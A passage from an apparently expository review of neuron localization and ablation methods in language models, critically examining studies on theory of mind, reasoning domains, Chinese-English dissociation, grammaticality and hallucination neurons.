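Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between tasks with the Jaccard index. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The formal reasoning tasks included sums in symbols, sums in words, logic and Python code, so their overlap doesn't depend on a single notation. Disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The within-domain effect was smallest for social reasoning, at 7.9 points, and was not significantly different from the effect on other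 domains.

The domains differ most in their highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The models may therefore have a small specialised group of neurons for each domain and a much larger group that contributes to all of them.

Some of the pairs are far from minimal. In a buoyancy task, one version has a hollow rubber duck in a bath and the other a heavy iron chain in a swimming pool. The correct answer changes from "floats" to "sinks", but almost every other word in the scenario changes too. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share one template, with two solved examples before the question. A neuron that responds only to the template scores zero, because the template is the same in both versions. But neurons that carry an answer from the solved examples to the end of the prompt could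 score highly in all seven tasks. Three of the social tasks use a similar template, so the researchers could test this explanation by checking whether those three overlap more with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do.

Han and colleagues tested whether similar subject matter explains the overlap. They used four measures of how similar each pair of tasks' prompts were, then ran regressions to find out whether belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons. It did with all four. The domain coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures, and 0.14 with the fourth, SBERT, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. SBERT is the best available measure of meaning, and it accounts for more of the domain effect than the others do, but not all of it.

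As another control, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a small model that fails at nearly all the reasoning tasks. It separated language from the other domains but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The stimuli alone are therefore not enough to produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and probably represents meaning less precisely, so this comparison doesn't show that the pattern depends on reasoning ability alone.

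### Intersecting several localizers

Researchers who use localizers can accept that every contrast has confounds and still defend the method by using several contrasts with different confounds. If the stimuli in one contrast differ in mental-state words and those in another differ in the type of answer, a unit that responds to both contrasts is unlikely to depend on either property. Neuroscientists have used this argument for theory of mind, where false-belief stories, economic games and stories about moral intentions all activate the same region of the human brain.

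In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on 20 language models to test whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). They had GPT-5 write new versions of material from brain-imaging studies to build four sets of localizer stimuli, with 1,400 items in total, on beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral intentions.

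The games give the closest match. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. Both conditions use this story, and one asks what Ben believes about Nora's offer while the other asks how much money he will have. The story's wording therefore can't explain a difference in activations between the conditions. But the questions still differ, and so do the kinds of answers, which are explanations in one condition and amounts of money in the other. Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activations just after the question, so these differences could affect the results.

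The belief and communication sets have several target conditions and several controls, so Tsvilodub and colleagues could intersect the contrasts. The beliefs set, for example, includes stories about desires as a second target and descriptions of people as a second control. Each unit's score is its lowest t across all pairings of a target j with a control k:

m = min over j and k of t(target j, control k)

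Suppose unit A has t values of 6.1, 5.0 and 0.4 in three pairings, and unit B has 3.2, 3.5 and 3.1. Unit A has the higher average, but its minimum is 0.4, compared with 3.1 for unit B. Unit A may be responding to a confound that two of the pairings share, while unit B responds to whatever all three have in common.

The paper's selection rule weakens this logic because it ranks units by the absolute value of m. Applied literally, the rule would rank a unit with t values of 3, 2 and −6 above one with 4, 4 and 4, even though the first unit responds much more to one of the controls than to one of the targets.

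Tsvilodub and colleagues used eight localizers. Five compared pooled targets with pooled controls, one for each of the four sets and one for all four together. The other three used the minimum across several comparisons. To test stability, they divided the stimuli into ten parts, selected units with nine of them and checked the response on the tenth, repeating this for each part. The pooled localizers passed at least eight of the ten tests. The minimum localizers were less stable, and the two with available results passed only five to seven. A minimum depends on the noisiest comparison, so removing confounds this way also reduces stability somewhat.

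They then set the selected units to zero and tested each model on the theory of mind and pragmatics datasets where it had scored above chance (19 to 24 per model). As a control, they disabled the same number of units that had shown almost no difference between the conditions. The table gives the average effects from a regression over all models and localizers, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Theory of mind | Pragmatics |
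|---|---|---|
| Drop compared with the intact model | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) |
| Extra drop compared with the control units | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

Disabling the units that the researchers had chosen for theory of mind also hurt performance on pragmatics, as it would if the two abilities share units. But disabling the control units did about three-quarters as much damage. If the effects are in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of regression, the drop of 0.25 from disabling the theory-of-mind units would take a model from 60% accuracy to about 54%. The difference of 0.06 between those units and the control units would be about 1.5 percentage points.

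The evidence that the effect is specific to social reasoning is weaker still. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that the ablation would harm pragmatics more than general language ability, which they measured with two benchmarks. The estimated difference was 0.17, but the interval, from −0.07 to 0.41, includes zero, so the data don't confirm the prediction. Intersecting the contrasts didn't clearly change the effects of ablation either.

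The localizers also didn't converge as they do in the human brain. Those based on beliefs tended to select units in the middle and late layers, while those based on communicative intentions mostly selected units in the last layers. Only the localizers for beliefs and games selected units whose removal consistently did more damage than removing control units. The communicative-intentions localizer should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call its failure puzzling.

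Intersection can't remove something that all the contrasts share. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that disabling the units for beliefs and games harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of objects as they move, about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. In a false-belief story about keys that get moved, for example, the reader has to remember where the keys were and where they are now. A better control story would move the keys just as often but let every character watch, so both stories would require entity tracking but only one would involve a false belief.

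## Does disabling the located units remove that skill and leave others intact?

A model may not need the units that a localizer selects, so researchers disable (ablate) them and test the model again. If accuracy falls, the units contributed to the answers. But many kinds of damage that aren't specific to one skill can also lower a benchmark score, so the result means little until researchers compare it with other ablations.

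### What a convincing ablation needs

In this invented example, researchers disable three equal-sized sets of units and measure how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses on two skills.

| Disabled units | Loss on arithmetic | Loss on translation |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for arithmetic | 30 | 5 |
| Selected for translation | 8 | 25 |
| Random | 4 | 1 |

Disabling random units shows how much harm to expect from disabling any set of this size. The arithmetic units clearly matter more, since disabling them lowers the model's arithmetic score by 30 points. But most random units may be unimportant, so disabling a chosen set can lower scores more than disabling a random set does just because the chosen set contains units that many tasks depend on. Disabling units selected for another skill is a stricter comparison. The translation units also matter to the model's performance, yet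 disabling them lowers its arithmetic score by only 8 points.

The first two rows show a double dissociation. Disabling the arithmetic units harms arithmetic more than translation, and disabling the translation units does the reverse. Either result alone could have a simpler cause. For example, arithmetic might be easier to disrupt because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong, while a translation can still be acceptable with an odd word. That would explain the first result but not the second.

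This argument is exact if each loss equals k × g, where k is the severity of the damage and g is the fragility of the skill. The skill with the larger g then loses more whichever units the researchers disable, so no values of k and g can produce a double dissociation.

The random units should also come from the same layers as the selected ones and have activations of similar size. This matching matters most when researchers set units to zero. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1. It carries little information about the input, but later layers are tuned to a value of about 5, so zeroing the unit can do a lot of damage. Mean ablation avoids much of this problem by replacing each activation with its average. Counterfactual ablation, also known as activation patching, replaces each activation with its value on a paired input that has a different answer.

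### When a double dissociation reflects format

If the selected units pick a letter from the answer options, disabling them will lower the score on the multiple-choice benchmark that selected them, even if the skill is intact. Adding a second skill doesn't solve the problem when its benchmark has a different format. In another invented example, researchers select one set of units with multiple-choice arithmetic and the other with written translation, then test both skills in both formats:

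| Units selected with | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Arithmetic, written | Translation, multiple choice | Translation, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice arithmetic | 30 | 2 | 28 | 3 |
| Written translation | 3 | 26 | 2 | 25 |

Testing each skill only in its original format would produce just the outer two columns, which show a clear double dissociation. The inner columns show that the units handle formats. Without the supposed arithmetic units, the model can still do arithmetic when it writes out the answer, but it can no longer do multiple-choice translation. The test items therefore need a different format from the items used to select the units.

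The ablations in earlier sections meet only some of these standards. AlKhamissi and colleagues had a random control for their language units but couldn't show that other skills survived. Kim and colleagues tested some of their ablations in a new format but reported no random control.

### Units for false beliefs and hard sums

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues apply a stricter test to the localizers for theory of mind and demanding tasks. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the study that introduced these localizers for language models.

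They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion weights. The stimuli were the same as before, with ten stories or 100 sums per condition. For each localizer, they set 1% of the units to zero in three ways:

- the top units, with the highest t
- the bottom units, with the lowest t
- random units, drawn 15 times for each model

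They then tested the models on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Material | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Short generated stories about false beliefs | 231 |
| OpenToM | Longer stories about false beliefs | 686 |
| FanToM | Conversations in which some characters miss information | 642 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 4,914 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 540 |
| MMStar | Questions on science, logic and perception with images | 1,500 |

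Disabling the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than disabling the controls. On MATH, disabling the bottom units lowered it significantly more than disabling either the top units or the random ones. Jamaa and colleagues also found that disabling the units selected with sums lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than disabling the units selected with theory-of-mind stories.

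The bottom units are a less neutral control than the paper suggests. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated and call the damage from disabling them unexpected. But their procedure ranks units by signed t, so the bottom units are those that respond most reliably in the opposite direction. In the arithmetic localizer, these units respond more strongly to easy sums than to hard ones. A unit with a t of −8 distinguishes the two kinds of sum as well as a unit with a t of 8, and either could matter for mathematics. Units with a t near 0, like the controls that Tsvilodub and colleagues used, would be a better baseline.

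The paper's formula also uses signed activations, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues used magnitudes. If a unit's activation goes from −1 on easy sums to −3 on hard ones, the formula ranks it near the bottom even though it responds more strongly to the hard sums. These problems affect the comparison with the bottom units but not the one with random units.

Jamaa and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the stimuli are too narrow. The arithmetic problems involve only addition and subtraction, so they suggest including multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For theory of mind, they suggest a second contrast from neuroscience, which compares 48 stories about physical or emotional pain with 48 versions without the painful elements. Units that respond to both contrasts would be better candidates than units that respond to only one.

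The other explanation is that they disabled the wrong kind of unit. They recorded only the output of each layer, and complex reasoning may depend on components inside the layers. This is plausible because each coordinate of a layer's output is a running total of contributions from many layers, so zeroing one removes a little of many different signals. Zeroing a neuron inside a layer removes only that neuron's contribution.

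Noise may also contribute to the result. With only ten stories per condition, the theory-of-mind localizer may select units that are little better than random. Disabling them would then do about as much damage as disabling random units, which is what Jamaa and colleagues found. The arithmetic localizer has ten times as many items and should select more consistent units. If some of those units have a general function, disabling them would harm theory of mind more than disabling the nearly random theory-of-mind units.

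The test also scores answers differently from the original. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared a model's scores for the candidate answers. Jamaa and colleagues had the model generate a letter, so it could also lose points by failing to respond in the required form. Their t-tests treat each model as one observation, which leaves 11 observations for the text benchmarks and 5 for those with images, so they could have missed a small specific effect. But if a localizer isolated theory of mind, disabling the units it selects should at least impair theory of mind more than disabling units selected by a localizer based on sums.

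### Chinese and English in 17 models

Two languages should be easier to separate than two kinds of reasoning, especially when they have different writing systems. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion weights. The experiment, reported in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, was part of an audit of claims that language models resemble brains.

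Researchers used 44 pairs of Chinese and English sentences with the same meaning, 32 for selecting neurons and 12 for testing. For each language, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's loss and ranked the neurons by the average size of the result. They then set the top neurons to zero and measured how much the loss rose in both languages.

Writing Δ(A, B) for the rise in loss on language B after disabling the neurons selected for language A, the selectivity of each set is:

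- Chinese selectivity = Δ(Chinese, Chinese) − Δ(Chinese, English)
- English selectivity = Δ(English, English) − Δ(English, Chinese)

A full double dissociation requires both values to be significantly positive. Chinese selectivity met this condition in all 17 models, but English selectivity did so in only five. The interaction, which is the sum of the two selectivities, was significantly positive in all 17. Four of the models illustrate the pattern:

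| Model | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +3.7 | +6.5 |
| Ministral-8B | +6.8 | +1.1 | +7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.8 | −0.7 | +9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +8.8 | −4.2 | +4.6 |

In Llama-3.1-70B, disabling the "English" neurons harmed performance in Chinese more than in English. The interaction is still positive because disabling the Chinese neurons also harmed Chinese more than English, and by a larger margin.

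A difference in fragility can produce this result. Suppose any damage raises the loss on Chinese by F more than the loss on English, and disabling a language's own neurons raises the loss on that language by a further m. Chinese selectivity is then m + F and English selectivity is m − F. Their sum is 2m, so F cancels out. For Llama-3.1-70B, these equations give m = 2.3 and F = 6.5. Both sets of neurons would be somewhat specific to their language, but the fragility of Chinese would hide this in the English half of the test.

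The calculation assumes that the effects add up. If severity and fragility multiply instead, as in the k × g model, the interaction is:

(k for Chinese neurons − k for English neurons) × (g for Chinese − g for English)

If k is 3 for the Chinese neurons and 1 for the English neurons, and g is 3 for Chinese and 1 for English, the interaction is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, which is positive even though neither set of neurons is specific to a language. The paper reports the two selectivities for each model but not the four separate losses, so it is unclear which account fits the 12 models that lack a full dissociation. The k × g model can't fully explain the results for the five models that have one.

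The result also depended on how the researchers selected the neurons. Wu and colleagues repeated the test in nine models, this time selecting the neurons whose activations differed most between the languages, regardless of their effect on the loss. Chinese and English selectivity were then each significant in seven of the nine models. Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, but since the counts are equal, the asymmetry seems to have disappeared instead. A neuron can be very active on English text without affecting the loss much, so the two methods may select different neurons.

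Wu and colleagues conclude only that some language-specific structure can be located in most models, which is a modest result given that Chinese and English use completely different scripts. However, they used only twelve test sentences per language, and the English neurons may be hard to isolate because a model may process Chinese partly with components that developed mainly on English text. Disabling those components should then harm both languages.

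### Separate neurons for four domains

Han and colleagues provide the best evidence that ablation can affect one ability and largely spare others. Disabling one task's neurons did about ten times as much damage within that task's domain as outside it.

Several design choices make this a strong test. Han and colleagues kept only tasks on which the model answered both versions of a pair correctly at least 60% of the time, so they weren't looking for skills the model lacked. They selected 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. They never tested neurons on the task used to select them, and the new task often had a different format. For example, they could select neurons using sums written in symbols, then test them on sums written in words or on Python code.

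They used counterfactual ablation. For the problem 132 − 129, for instance, they gave the selected neurons the activations those neurons would have had on 130 − 129, while the rest of the model processed the original problem.

| Domain | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains without this domain's neurons | Loss in this domain without other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
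| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning come close to the ideal result. Disabling the neurons for one barely affects the other. Fragility can't explain this, because performance in each domain drops most when its own neurons are disabled. Neurons for other domains are also a stricter control than random neurons, because they too are important to the model. The evidence for physical reasoning is weaker but significant, while the differences for social reasoning are not significant.

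### How much of the skill the ablation removes

Counterfactual ablation removes information from the selected neurons and also gives them activations that point to a wrong answer, so part of the loss comes from pushing the model toward that answer. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with two other methods. The table shows the average loss within each domain.

| Domain | Paired input | Average activation | Zero |
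|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Replacing the neurons' activations with averages or zeros caused losses of 0.3 to 1.3 points across domains. The ablation was still selective in every domain, so the main result doesn't depend on giving the model misleading activations. Neurons selected with one task in a domain contribute to the domain's other tasks, but the model kept most of each skill without them.

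Disabling more neurons removes more of the skill but also does more damage elsewhere. In the same model, again with counterfactual ablation, replacing the top 0.1% of neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points within a domain and about 2 points outside it. Replacing the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points outside it. This fits the earlier finding that the domains differ most in their highest-scoring neurons.

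Han and colleagues also tested free-text output by asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model's physics was still correct but its grammar was faulty. When they instead set the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons to zero, its grammar was correct but its physics was wrong. The neurons had been selected using short answers, so this tests them in a very different format. A single example can't show how often this happens, so a larger set of open-ended questions would be a useful next test.

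### Neurons that write the answer

The type of answer each task requires may confound these results. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and most of the selected neurons are in the middle and late layers. Some may help to write the answer rather than work it out. Most of the formal reasoning tasks have numbers as answers, in digits or words, while none of the social tasks do. Neurons that help to write numbers would therefore look like formal reasoning neurons, and disabling them would leave social reasoning intact.

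The paper's controls for similar meaning compare the prompts but not the answers. A better test would use sums to select neurons, then measure how much disabling them lowers performance on syllogisms, which have no numbers in their answers. If performance dropped clearly more on syllogisms than on social tasks, a reduced ability to write numbers couldn't explain the difference. This confound is less of a problem for physical reasoning, where the tasks use different pairs of answers, such as "floats" and "sinks" or "absorbs" and "reflects".

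These results may differ from those of Jamaa and colleagues for several reasons. Han and colleagues selected neurons for their estimated effect on the answer, not just for their response to a contrast. Most of their tasks had around 1,000 pairs of items, and they disabled neurons inside the layers instead of coordinates of the running total. Their models were also larger on average, and all of them could do the tasks. Zeroing alone doesn't explain the difference, because Han and colleagues' ablations were still selective when they set the neurons to zero.

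### How broadly to define the skills

The outcome of such tests depends on how researchers group tasks. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) divided tasks into formal linguistic ones, which concern grammar and the forms and meanings of words, and functional ones, which include reasoning and recalling facts. Han and colleagues say that Hanna's team found "some degree of separation", but object that the functional group combines abilities that depend on different systems in the human brain.

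Their reported averages show a 1.0% overlap between language and reasoning tasks, and imply an overlap of about 4.4% between tasks from different reasoning domains. Under the broader grouping, with all 38 reasoning tasks in one functional group, the average overlap within that group would be about 7.7%. Comparing 7.7% with 1.0% would reveal the boundary around language but not the divisions within reasoning, so the two studies' conclusions are compatible.

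Researchers can also try to exclude shared components from the ablation. Some of the weights that matter most for mathematics also help the model read any question, so finding those weights is not enough to isolate the skill. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) aims to isolate mathematical reasoning using only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model without gradients.

One way to keep other skills intact is to exclude the weights that other tasks also use. Suppose 1,000 weights rank highest for mathematics, and 700 of them also rank highly for general text, leaving 300 to disable. If the general text contains few numbers, weights for reading digits will remain among the 300. If it contains many calculations, weights that do mathematics may be excluded. The choice of comparison tasks therefore determines which weights count as specific to mathematics.

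Subtraction also makes the follow-up test easier to pass. The researcher has already excluded the weights that matter most for the comparison tasks, so disabling the weights that are left in the set should leave those tasks mostly intact. To show that other skills survive, the researcher has to test tasks that weren't used in the subtraction.

### Information that random units also carry

A comparison with random units can show why a classifier's success on a few selected units is weak evidence that a skill resides there, though researchers sometimes rely on such evidence. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell ordinary sentences from copies corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The classifiers also recognised grammatical sentences in BLiMP and other test sets, so they had learned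 to detect more than these crude errors.

They then trained classifiers on small sets of units. They used lasso, which sets most of a classifier's weights to zero, to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of the units from all layers. For comparison, they drew 30 random sets of each size. The classifiers worked even with 0.01% of the units, or about ten. But random units also carried the signal, and the selected units had the largest advantage when the sets were smallest.

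A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each random unit separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by only 0.1 standard deviations, and the units' noise is independent. Combining n units gives a separation of 0.1 × √n. A model with 131,072 units has 13 units in a 0.01% sample and 655 in a 0.5% sample. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is:

- 0.60 for 13 random units
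- 0.96 for 655 random units
- 0.90 for 13 selected units that each separate the sentences by 0.5 standard deviations

A classifier using the 655 random units classifies sentences very well, but almost any other random set of that size would work equally well. The classifier's accuracy is therefore no evidence of where the model processes grammar.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the signal is widely distributed but a small number of units carry a disproportionate share. They add that grammaticality could be localised to a handful of units. The classifiers support the claim about how the information is distributed, but locating the skill would require disabling units and measuring the effect.

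In experiments on concepts such as Paris, Wu and colleagues also found that the single neuron that best detected a concept could not control the model's output by itself. Forcing that neuron to a fixed activation made the text worse without introducing the concept. Adding a direction made up of many units did steer the text towards the concept.

### Selected units with close substitutes

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used detection and ablation tests to re-examine a claim that a few neurons predict and influence hallucination, which is when a model states something false or unsupported. Hallucination is a behaviour rather than a skill, but the method for locating it is the same. The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and compared the questions it always answered correctly with those it never answered correctly. A classifier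 selected 4 to 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons, depending on the dataset, and predicted the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.97.

The effect of ablation was much smaller. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, disabling nine selected neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Disabling random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their test compares the ablated model with the intact one, so it doesn't establish that the one-percentage-point difference between selected and random neurons is real. They also acknowledge that they haven't ruled out general damage to the model.

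Most of the selected neurons had close substitutes. Across three datasets, 19 of 22 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, lasso tends to keep only one, and small changes in the data can alter which one it keeps. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the selected sets had an average Jaccard index of only 0.45 to 0.69. They argue that researchers should evaluate detection and localisation separately.

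Substitute units also make a failed ablation harder to interpret. If ten neurons carry the same signal and a researcher disables one, the model may perform almost as well as before, even though it uses that signal. This could be one reason why Bhandari and colleagues gained no clear advantage from fine-tuning selected modules instead of random ones, and it could also have hidden specific effects in the study by Jamaa and colleagues. Researchers could disable a whole group of correlated neurons and compare the damage with that from disabling an equally large correlated group selected for another skill. If only the skill in question fails, and fails in several formats, they have much better evidence that the group supports it.
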